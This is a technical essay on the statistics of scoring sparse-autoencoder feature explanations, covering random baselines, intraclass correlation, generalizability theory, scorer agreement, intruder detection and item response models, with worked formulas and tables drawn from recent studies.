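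I think comparisons should report the raw score alongside the score that remains after subtracting a random model's. An explanation that says a feature fires on "trainers" can be correct whether or not the model has learned anything, so someone who only needs accurate labels should care about the raw score. But most comparisons of layers or models are meant to show something about what the model represents, and a score that a random network can match is weak evidence of that.

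### Why each model and layer needs its own baseline

A single baseline subtracted from every score would leave all the differences between them unchanged. The correction helps a comparison of dictionaries 1 and 2 only if each has its own:

$$\Delta = (Y_1 - B_1) - (Y_2 - B_2)$$

There is good evidence that baselines differ with model size and layer. Heap and colleagues found that scores rise with model size in both random and trained models, and that in the Pythia models up to 410M, scores also fall with depth in both. A researcher comparing raw scores could therefore conclude that larger models or earlier layers have learned clearer concepts, even though the same trends appear without any learning.

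Korznikov and colleagues did not publish explanation scores for every layer, but their other measures show how much a baseline can change a comparison. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

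| Measure | Layer 12: trained / soft-frozen | Layer 19: trained / soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.721 / 0.659 | 0.806 / 0.758 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 / 0.728 | 0.512 / 0.509 |

On causal editing, layer 12 scores 0.21 higher than layer 19, but the gap is almost the same for the soft-frozen dictionaries, and subtracting their scores leaves a difference of about 0.01. On probing, layer 19 scores 0.085 higher than layer 12 before this subtraction and 0.014 lower after it. Standard deviations across three training runs are roughly 0.03, so the reversal is not meaningful, but layer 19 no longer has a lead.

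Even two dictionaries for the same layer can need different baselines. Chen rebuilt centred fuzzing windows for two dictionaries at layer 8 of GPT-2, and the middle-token rule scored 0.989 for one and 0.882 for the other. This difference comes from where their features fire within a window and doesn't depend on the explainer or scorer.

Most published comparisons don't include the necessary baselines. Paulo and colleagues list one score for a random dictionary beside their results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and its size suggests it belongs to Gemma. If random directions in Llama scored 0.60 instead of 0.55, subtracting the random score would eliminate the Llama features' 0.05 lead on fuzzing.

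A useful baseline should match the real dictionary in everything except the part under test. That includes the number of features, the number active on each token, the training data, and the cut-off for rare features. Otherwise, subtracting the baseline's score would introduce the density effects it should cancel. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their restricted versions alongside any new design. Each dictionary in their experiments took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so training all three adds roughly a day and a half for a model of that size.

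The correction also makes the comparison noisier, because it combines four averages instead of two. Given the spread of scores that Paulo and colleagues found, a raw gap of 0.03 is twice its standard error with about 175 features from each dictionary. For a corrected gap of 0.03 to be twice its standard error, the comparison needs about 350 features from each dictionary and each baseline, or somewhat fewer if the baseline scores vary less. These estimates cover only the error from sampling features. A second training run would give different features and perhaps a different baseline, so Korznikov and colleagues also advise repeating training with several random seeds.

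## How much of a score belongs to the feature

An explanation score normally comes from a single run, with one sample of passages, one explanation and one scorer. If a second run gives the same feature a very different score, the first score is weak evidence about the feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by rescoring the same features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They concluded that pipeline choices affect scores more than the dictionary's design does. Their data show that individual features' scores were unstable in their pipeline, but provide weaker evidence about comparisons between dictionaries.

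### The intraclass correlation

Suppose feature i gets the score Y in run j. A simple model splits the score into three parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, f is the feature's stable departure from that average, and e is whatever changes from run to run. The variances of f and e are called variance components. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the stable share of the total:

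$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With k runs per feature, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ICC}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

MS_B is k times the variance of the features' average scores, and MS_W is the typical variance of a feature's scores around its own average. The estimate is negative when the features' averages differ by less than noise alone would produce.

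For example, suppose three features score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 in one run and 0.84, 0.56 and 0.70 in the next. Their ICC is 0.96. If the second run had instead given them 0.56, 0.70 and 0.84, the ICC would be −0.30. Every run averages 0.70, so the average can stay the same even if individual features' scores change a lot between runs.

Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and anything under 0.50 as poor.

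### Scoring the same features again

The main experiments used one dictionary of 16,000 features for Pythia-160M and one of 65,000 for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Each experiment covered roughly 160 to 270 features. Google's Gemini Flash wrote each explanation from up to ten passages and also acted as scorer. The researchers varied four things:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (the dictionaries' training data), the web text collection C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code
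- the draw, meaning which ten passages they sampled from the 100 where the feature fired most strongly (five draws)
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
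| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except in fuzzing, scores were much more stable when the explanation changed than when the passages changed. In all five draws, for example, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The explanation can't account for the spread in simulation scores, so the researchers attribute it to the test passages. Comparing explanations is therefore not a quick way to check whether scores are stable.

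The instability matters most to people choosing features to study or to steer a model with. Judging by the published overlap figures for detection on Pythia, two wordings of the explanations shared about nine of their ten highest-scoring features, while two draws shared about one, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Both counts are rough because detection scores here move in steps of 0.05, so many features tie for a place in the top ten.

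A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped no more than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, even though both contain a lot of general web text.

### Short tests and shifting averages

Some of this instability comes from the particular tests. Each detection score is based on at most ten firing passages and ten random ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, compared with medians around 0.75 in their work. When nearly all features score close to chance, their scores differ little, so even modest noise makes the ICC low. The fuzzing results may therefore reflect a weak version of the task more than a defect of fuzzing in general.

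Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for every token, but the scorer's task in their published prompt is to give one number per passage. If they ran that prompt, each simulation score is a correlation over a few passages. With 20 passages, a correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.23, about as large as the spread they observed between features within a draw.

Average simulation scores also swung widely between draws, and in the same order on both models:

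| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Independent random samples for hundreds of features should not produce such a pattern. A shared random seed could produce it, for instance by choosing passages of the same rank for every feature. The type of ICC used for draws treats a shift as error even when it affects all features equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. The shift therefore explains why the values are negative, but they remain low without it.

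### From features to dictionaries

van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the score variance comes from four pipeline sources (corpus, draw, explainer and wording) and how much from dictionary design, or "architecture". The designs were BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token, Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries, and a standard SAE. The four pipeline sources together outweighed architecture on every metric and both models. Architecture's share was at most 2% on Pythia and 15% on Apertus. Some figures differ between the paper's text and appendix, such as the draw's share of the variance in simulation on Pythia, which is 59% in one and 50% in the other, but architecture is the smaller source in both.

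These shares are hard to interpret. In the appendix they add up to about 100%, leaving nothing for stable differences between features, even though the statistical model has a term for them. The appendix also attributes 60% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia to the corpus, but mean detection ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. Differences of that size would explain about 1% of the variance between individual scores. The other 59 percentage points probably come from individual features scoring higher on one corpus and lower on another.

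Architecture can't contribute that kind of variance, because feature 209 in one dictionary has no counterpart in another. The researchers could only compare the dictionaries' overall scores. A like-for-like comparison would use averages throughout. The largest differences between average scores for Pythia are listed below.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus (four) | 0.138 | 0.033 |
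| Draw (five) | 0.646 | 0.018 |
| Explainer (two) | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Wording (four versions) | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Architecture (three) | 0.154 | 0.021 |

On this measure, architecture affects simulation scores about as much as the corpus does, though the draw still has by far the largest effect. Architecture affects detection scores more than the draw, explainer or wording does.

The Apertus results give a stronger reason for caution when comparing dictionaries. In the architecture experiment, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.700 on detection, against 0.619 for Matryoshka and 0.618 for the standard SAE. The paper calls all the architecture effects on Apertus small, but this gap is about 0.7 standard deviations if the samples were of similar size. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK dictionary scored only 0.617 with what should have been the same settings. That drop is about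 as large as its apparent advantage over the other two designs. The spread between features was also about three times as large in the architecture experiment. One possible cause is that the experiments included different numbers of features with fewer than ten firing passages, which made up about half of the active features on Apertus.

Even if correctly estimated, an architecture share of zero could mean either that the scores are too crude to detect real differences or that the three dictionaries are about equally easy to explain. The dictionaries were trained on the same activations, and on Pythia they are also the same size. To distinguish between the two possibilities, researchers need dictionaries that are known to differ. Paulo and colleagues tested one such dictionary, a random one, and its much lower scores show that the method can detect large differences.

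Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that they used one scorer and one layer per model, and they don't claim that the result holds for other scorers or layers.

### Averaging over several draws

A researcher who needs reliable scores for individual features can average over several draws. If one draw has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula from educational testing gives the reliability of an average over m draws:

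$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad m = \frac{\rho_m\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho_m)}$$

For detection on Pythia, the ICC (ρ) is 0.18. Reaching 0.75 takes 0.75 × 0.82 / (0.18 × 0.25) = 13.7, or 14 draws. The 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.13 to 0.23, so the number of draws needed could be between 10 and 21. On Apertus, where ρ is 0.07, it would take about 40 draws. If the true ρ is zero, no number of draws is enough.

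The formula assumes that every draw measures the same stable quantity with equal noise, and that the errors in different draws are independent. The errors are not independent here, because fourteen draws of ten passages make 140 and the pool holds only 100, so the draws must overlap. Averaging enough draws would give an accurate score for those 100 passages, which all come from the top of the feature's activity range. Scoring the feature's weaker activity would require other passages.

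Each draw also produces a new explanation, so an average over 14 draws measures how well the explainer usually does on this feature rather than the score of any single explanation a user will read. To score one particular explanation, it is better to keep it unchanged and test it on more passages. If all the noise came from the test passages, a test ten times as long, like that of Paulo and colleagues, would have a reliability of about 0.68.

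Repeated draws are a poor use of money when the aim is to compare dictionaries. With n features and m draws each, the variance of a dictionary's average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

For a fixed number of scores nm, the standard error is smallest when m is 1, meaning each feature is scored once. With detection on Pythia, scoring 250 features in one draw gives a standard error of about 0.0035. Scoring the same features in fourteen draws reduces it to 0.0017, but using the same number of scores on 3,500 different features reduces it to 0.0009. Neither approach removes a shift that affects every feature in a draw, like the one in the simulation scores.

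For this reason, the stability check that van der Ben and colleagues recommend is sensible for choosing features but less suited to comparing dictionary averages. They advise researchers to rerun the scoring under several conditions and to treat a metric with an ICC below 0.5 with caution. A pipeline can fail this check and still give accurate dictionary averages, and a change of corpus can shift every score without making the pipeline fail.

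### Generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula handles one source of noise. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the calculation to several. The researcher first names the object of measurement, here the feature, and the "facets", which are conditions that could have been different, such as the passages p and the explainer e. A first study estimates a variance component for each facet and each combination. The researcher then uses those components to predict the reliability of other designs. For an average over n_p sets of passages and n_e explainers, the reliability is

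$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{fp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{fe}^2}{n_e} + \dfrac{\sigma_{fpe}^2}{n_p n_e}}$$

The component σ²_fp is large if some features score well on one set of passages and others score well on another. With a single facet, the formula reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula.

For Apertus, detection had an ICC of 0.85 across explainers but 0.07 across draws of passages. These results are compatible because both explainers worked from the same passages, so any luck in the choice of passages counted as a stable property of the feature. If both experiments describe the same population, and disagreement between explainers is fresh noise in each run, then roughly 7% of the variance belongs to the feature, 78% to the combination of feature and passages, and 15% to everything else. Ten explainers with one set of passages would then have a reliability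 of 0.08, while one explainer with ten sets would reach 0.43. The exact figures are uncertain because the two experiments chose their passages differently, but extra explainers can't make up for too few passages.

Gui (2026) carried out a full study of this kind on automated essay marking in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*. Twenty-four marking systems scored two essays from each of 300 candidates. Differences in how harshly the systems marked overall accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. Stable differences between candidates accounted for 31%, and nearly all the rest came from particular candidates doing better on one essay or with one system. Averaging over both essays and all 24 systems gave a reliability of 0.77. The same formula gives about 0.32 for one essay marked by one system.

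Gui also found that dependability fell slightly, from 0.88 for the essays with the least varied vocabulary to 0.84 for those with the most varied. Rare features may likewise be harder to score consistently than common ones. A single ICC could hide that difference, so it would be worth estimating the ICC separately within each density band.

In this theory, reliability can be relative or absolute. Relative reliability, given by the formula above, ignores shifts that affect everything equally, and is enough for ranking features within one run. Absolute reliability counts those shifts as error, so it matters when comparing scores from different papers.

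When we compare dictionaries, the object of measurement should be the dictionary. The crucial component is the interaction between dictionary and pipeline. For example, dictionary A might beat B on the Pile but lose on Wikipedia, or win with one explainer and lose with another. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the rest of the pipeline fixed when they compared designs, so we can't tell from their results how large this interaction is. Measuring it would require scoring every dictionary under every combination of conditions, or a balanced selection of them.

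Training runs should be another facet. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work which found that dictionaries trained with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. Chanin audited SAEBench's metrics, partly by rescoring a fixed SAE with new seeds. Two metrics failed several checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs. Both measure the effects of editing features, but the same rescoring test would work for explanation scores.

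### Agreement between scorers

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the scoring model, which van der Ben and colleagues held fixed. Their paper, *C2R*, introduces a training method that discourages a dictionary from splitting one concept among several features. To check their explanation scores, they rescored five dictionary designs with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the design. GPT-5's scores were slightly lower on average, by 0.002 to 0.009, and ranked the five designs in the same order.

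This is good evidence that swapping one of these scorers for the other makes little difference. It is weaker evidence about scorers in general, because both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. Paulo and colleagues found that a much smaller scorer lowered the median score by several hundredths.

Agreement between scorers also doesn't make a ranking of dictionaries reliable. The two scorers agreed on an order for the designs, and four of the five designs had averages between 0.912 and 0.924 with GPT-5-mini. But when Jin and colleagues trained each of those four designs five times at one sparsity level, the averages lay between 0.930 and 0.931, and the order mostly disappeared.

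Three people also explained and judged 30 features. Their answers for individual passages matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but their feature scores correlated with the model's at only 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. The match rate is high because most passages are easy to judge. The correlation is more informative here because differences between features depend on the few passages where judges disagree.

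### Scoring features without explanations

A low explanation score may mean that the feature is confusing or that the explainer missed an obvious pattern. Item response models try to separate these causes statistically, but researchers can also measure interpretability without an explanation. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) calls a feature interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

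Their main test is intruder detection, an odd-one-out task like the one Jedryszek and Crook used on proteins. Four passages of 32 tokens activate the feature, and a fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The feature's score is how often the judge finds the intruder over many such sets, and guessing would give 20%. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activity range, so the test can also measure whether weak activity is as easy to recognise as strong activity. All five passages have marked tokens. The intruder's are chosen at random, but their number matches the average of the other four. This makes it harder to find the intruder by counting marks, a cue Chen found in stored fuzzing tests.

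The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% on the strongest activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.83. The researchers usually scored higher than Claude, so Claude was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

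Noise probably lowers this correlation. The humans saw only 10 to 20 sets per feature, and at 64% accuracy a score from 15 sets has a standard error of 0.12.

An earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025), compared how well several measures correlated with human intruder accuracy on 56 features.

| Measure | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
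| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Intruder detection has an advantage in this comparison because the humans and the model did the same task, while fuzzing and detection scores also depend on an explanation that the humans never saw. The table therefore shows that a language model can stand in for a person on the intruder task, but not that the intruder task is the best measure of whether people can understand a feature. With 56 features, the 95% interval is about 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude and 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing.

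The choice of judge also matters. Four larger models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, but Llama 3.1 8B correlated with them at only 0.58 to 0.65 and was right just 27% of the time. Two people correlated at 0.87 on 40 features, with three to five sets per feature. So few independent trials would normally produce less agreement, so the two people may have judged the same sets.

Example embedding, the cheapest of the measures, replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector. It tests whether a new firing passage q is closer to known firing passages e⁺ than to non-firing ones e⁻:

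$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i} \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_{i} \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

The researchers repeat the calculation for non-firing passages so that they can compute an AUROC. In the 2025 version, the measure barely separated passages from different tenths of a feature's activity range. The AUROCs were close to 0.5 except in comparisons with the strongest tenth, where they reached 0.64 to 0.70. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the embedding model wasn't registering which tokens were marked. For the 2026 version, they trained a larger embedding model on the task.

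They also used the intruder task to test whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the feature's activation range. When four passages had the strongest activations and one had the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If most features stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%. A feature's score therefore depends on which activation strengths the test includes, whether or not the test uses an explanation.

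Intruder detection uses no explanation, so its scores don't depend on the explainer or on choices such as how many passages to show it and how to phrase the prompt. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the explainer mattered far less than the passages, and intruder detection still depends on a sample of passages. Its intruders usually have nothing to do with the feature, which can inflate the scores of rare features, just as random negatives do in detection. Single-word features of an untrained model would also be easy to recognise. The test also can't show whether the explanations people read are any good, because it doesn't use them.

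## Separating feature difficulty from explainer ability

If five explainers describe the same feature and all five explanations score poorly, the feature is probably hard to explain. If only one scores poorly, that explainer probably missed the pattern. Item response theory (IRT) turns this reasoning into a statistical model. Examination boards use it to estimate pupils' ability and question difficulty together. Here, explainers would replace the pupils and features would replace the questions.

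Item response models are well established, but no published study appears to have fitted one to feature explanations, so this use of IRT is a proposal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected suitable data in *DECODE*. They had Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explain the same 16,384 features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, then scored every explanation in three ways, giving nine scores per feature. To tell failures of the dictionary from failures of the explainer, they built a visual tool in which people sort features into categories such as "noisy activation", where the feature has no coherent pattern, and "missed context", where the explainers overlooked a shared topic or tone. Researchers could try to make a similar distinction from the scores alone by fitting an item response model.

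### The Rasch model and a floor for guessing

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch devised the simplest item response model. It gives explainer e an ability θ and feature i a difficulty b, and sets the log-odds of success equal to their difference:

$$\log\frac{P_{ei}}{1-P_{ei}} = \theta_e - b_i \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad P_{ei} = \sigma(\theta_e - b_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_e-b_i)}}$$

A success is one correct prediction by the scorer, for instance that a passage activates the feature. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. The probability of success, P, is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one logit higher and 0.88 when it is two logits higher.

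In this form P falls towards zero for very hard features, but guessing scores 0.5 on a balanced test. The model therefore needs a floor:

$$P_{ei} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\theta_e - b_i) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \theta_e - b_i = \log\frac{2P_{ei}-1}{2-2P_{ei}}$$

A score of 0.75 now means that ability equals difficulty. A score of 0.95 corresponds to +2.2 logits. A score of 0.55, the median for random directions in Gemma 2 9B, corresponds to −2.2 logits. Equal gaps in score can be unequal in logits. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 0.8 logits, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.35.

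Guessing also makes each verdict less informative. At a score of 0.75, estimating a difficulty to a given precision takes three times as many verdicts as it would if guessing never succeeded. At 0.55 it takes eleven times as many. With 200 independent verdicts and a known ability, the standard error of the difficulty is 0.24 logits at a score of 0.75 and 0.78 at 0.55, so the estimates are least precise for the features that are hardest to explain.

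The floor applies to the average over firing and non-firing passages, not to each kind separately. A scorer that guesses "no" 80% of the time is right on 80% of non-firing passages and 20% of firing ones, which averages to 50%. A model fitted to single verdicts should therefore have separate terms for the two kinds, or be fitted to the balanced total instead.

Some real scores also fall below the floor. The explanation about linking verbs scored 0.43 on detection, and no choice of ability and difficulty can produce that score. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that followers of Rasch treat poor fit as useful information about the items, the raters or the thing they are measuring, rather than as a reason to loosen the model.

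### Discrimination

Many researchers do loosen it, usually by adding a discrimination parameter a for each item:

$$P_{ei} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\sigma\bigl(a_i(\theta_e - b_i)\bigr)$$

A feature's discrimination is how sharply scores on that feature separate weak explainers from strong ones. A feature for a subtle legal distinction might have high discrimination, because only the best explainers notice the distinction.

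When features differ in discrimination, their order of difficulty can depend on the explainer. Suppose feature A has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and feature B has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A weak explainer with an ability of −1 scores 0.69 on A and 0.52 on B, while a strong one with an ability of 2 scores 0.87 on A and 0.98 on B. It's then unclear what it means to call B the harder feature. In the Rasch model, the curves never cross, so the order of difficulty is the same for every explainer.

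Discrimination varies widely among exam questions given to language models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the extended model, without a floor, to results from about 6,500 model entries on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Average discrimination was 1.93 for questions on high school government and politics and 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had none. A question with almost no discrimination has no meaningful difficulty, because the difficulty estimate divides by a number close to zero.

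Even so, the extra parameters may not improve predictions. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared three item response models on 22 benchmarks, with 172 language models as test-takers and about 217,000 questions. Neither discrimination nor an estimated guessing rate improved predictions over the Rasch model. Truong and colleagues think the likely reason is too few test-takers. A study with three explainers has far fewer, so it is very unlikely to be able to estimate a separate discrimination for every feature. The guessing floor of one half doesn't need to be estimated, because the test design fixes it.

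### A term for the scorer

A better scorer raises the scores of every explainer. The model can include this as another additive term, γ, for scorer s:

$$P_{eis} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\theta_e + \gamma_s - b_i)$$

Researchers who use language models to grade written answers already fit terms like this. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with five judge models, one offset per judge captured most of the disagreement. The judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits but ranked the test-takers almost identically. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that, in essay marking, the judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it on a 1,000-point scale, and that a judge's severity also changed with the quality of the essay. A single offset per judge would not capture that change, though the paper treats its size as an upper bound.

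A lenient judge gives everyone higher marks, but in detection each passage has a right answer, so a scorer that labels passages as firing too readily gains accuracy on firing passages and loses it on non-firing ones. The term γ is therefore closer to reading skill than to leniency. A weak scorer might also do especially badly on long explanations, which a single offset can't represent.

The study also has to combine explainers and scorers in a way that keeps their effects apart. Delisle and Tan had Qwen explain for Mistral to score, then swapped the roles. The difference between the two arrangements, in logits, is

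$$(\theta_Q + \gamma_M) - (\theta_M + \gamma_Q) = (\theta_Q - \theta_M) - (\gamma_Q - \gamma_M)$$

On random negatives, the scores were higher for all eight language models when Qwen wrote the explanations. Qwen may be the better explainer, or Mistral may be the better scorer, and the data fit both equally well. Having a third model score both sets of explanations would show which explainer is better, at least for that scorer.

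### Only differences matter

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore determine only differences, such as how much harder one feature is than another. Researchers have to choose the origin, for example by setting the average ability to zero. A scorer term needs a second such choice, because subtracting a constant from every ability and adding it to every γ also changes nothing. With discrimination parameters, the unit is arbitrary too. Takayama and Shimizu show that the transformation

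$$\theta^* = \frac{\theta - m}{s}, \qquad b^* = \frac{b - m}{s}, \qquad a^* = s\,a$$

gives the same predictions for any m and any positive s. A difficulty of 1.2 in one study and 1.2 in another therefore have nothing in common unless anchors connect the two scales.

A small invented table shows what the model can do. Three explainers describe three features, and two of the nine scores are missing.

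| Explainer | Pronouns | Buffers | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | – | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Weak | 0.75 | 0.63 | – |

The average scores are 0.81 for pronouns, 0.75 for buffers and 0.69 for reputation. These averages don't compare the features fairly, because the strong explainer was never run on the easiest feature and the weak one was never run on the hardest. The floor formula converts the scores to approximately the following logits.

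| Explainer | Pronouns | Buffers | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | – | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weak | 0 | −1 | – |

Each explainer is one logit above the next on every feature they share, and each feature is one logit harder than the one to its left. If the middle explainer's ability is zero, the abilities are 1, 0 and −1, and the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. The missing entries must then be 2 and −2 logits, or scores of 0.94 and 0.56. Filling them in changes the feature averages to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and widens the gap between the easiest and hardest features from 0.12 to 0.20.

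The middle explainer makes this possible. If the strong explainer had described only reputation and the weak one only pronouns, both would have scored 0.75, and no one could have told from the data whether the explainers or the features differed.

The Rasch model adds much less when no scores are missing. In a complete table with equal numbers of verdicts, the model without a floor ranks features in the same order as their average scores. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ways of ranking 20 language models on mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at every problem. Most rankings agreed closely with average accuracy. On one benchmark, a Rasch ranking had a rank correlation of 0.997 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. A study in which every explainer describes every feature could therefore report averages and lose little.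 The model becomes useful when different explainers have described different features, as in most comparisons between published results.

### Estimating with few explainers

Real scores are noisy, so the logits never line up as neatly as in the table. Estimation means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed verdicts most probable. If k of the n verdicts on an explanation are correct, the quantity to maximise is

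$$\sum_{e,i} \bigl[\,k_{ei}\log P_{ei} + (n_{ei}-k_{ei})\log(1-P_{ei})\,\bigr]$$

Takayama and Shimizu estimate the abilities with the item parameters held fixed, then the item parameters with the abilities held fixed, and repeat until the estimates settle. Truong and colleagues instead assume that the abilities follow a normal distribution and average over it while estimating the difficulties. With three explainers and thousands of features, it makes more sense to assume a distribution for the difficulties and estimate each explainer's ability directly.

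Any method without such an assumption has trouble with extreme scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that if nearly every test-taker passes or fails an item, its estimated difficulty runs towards minus or plus infinity. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used 32 models as test-takers, but there were still 43 of 500 coding tasks and 30 of 500 mathematics tasks that either all models solved on every run or all models failed on every run.

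If the floor is 0.5, any feature whose scores are all at or below 0.5 has this problem. When Paulo and colleagues scored random explanations by fuzzing, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.45 to 0.57, so a large share of random explanations fall below the floor by chance. Hariri and colleagues recommend using a prior in such cases. The prior pulls extreme estimates towards the average, but it also makes the hardest features look more alike than they are.

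The shortage of explainers is harder to fix. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of test-takers, while the error in abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. A study with thousands of features (the items) and three explainers (the test-takers) will therefore rank its explainers far more reliably than its features. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), on coding agents, cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. It follows their advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the estimation recovers the parameters used in the simulation. The same check would be useful when fitting an item response model to feature explanations.

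Repeated explanations from one explainer don't replace explanations from different explainers. If the Rasch model were exactly true, the number of explainers would hardly matter, because many attempts by one explainer would be enough to estimate the relative difficulty of every feature. But an explainer may be unusually bad at features about chemistry, for example, and its repeated attempts would make those features look hard for every explainer.

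Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers can help a little. Takayama and Shimizu's method accepts any response between 0 and 1, so it could use the scorer's probability that an answer is right. Their simulations started with 100 test-takers who had right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers.

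Mixing probabilities with right-or-wrong responses is risky, however. A scorer that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 every time averages 0.7 when scored by probability and 1.0 when scored as right or wrong. For 22 language models with MMLU results of both kinds, the right-or-wrong data tended to give higher ability estimates. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers counted the most probable option as the answer. Delisle and Tan computed AUROC from the scorer's log-odds of "yes" over "no", while other studies count verdicts, so a joint analysis of feature explanations would require the same choice.

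### Writers, readers and expressions

The nearest existing study measures how well language models communicate. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, gave one model an arithmetic expression to rewrite as a short story problem, without mathematical symbols. Another model read the problem and tried to recover the expression, and a program checked the answer. Sixteen models took both roles in every combination on 2,450 expressions. The writer corresponds to the explainer, the reader to the scorer and the expression to the feature. They fitted

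$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + \theta_{\text{reader}} + \beta_{\text{writer}} - \delta_{\text{expression}}$$

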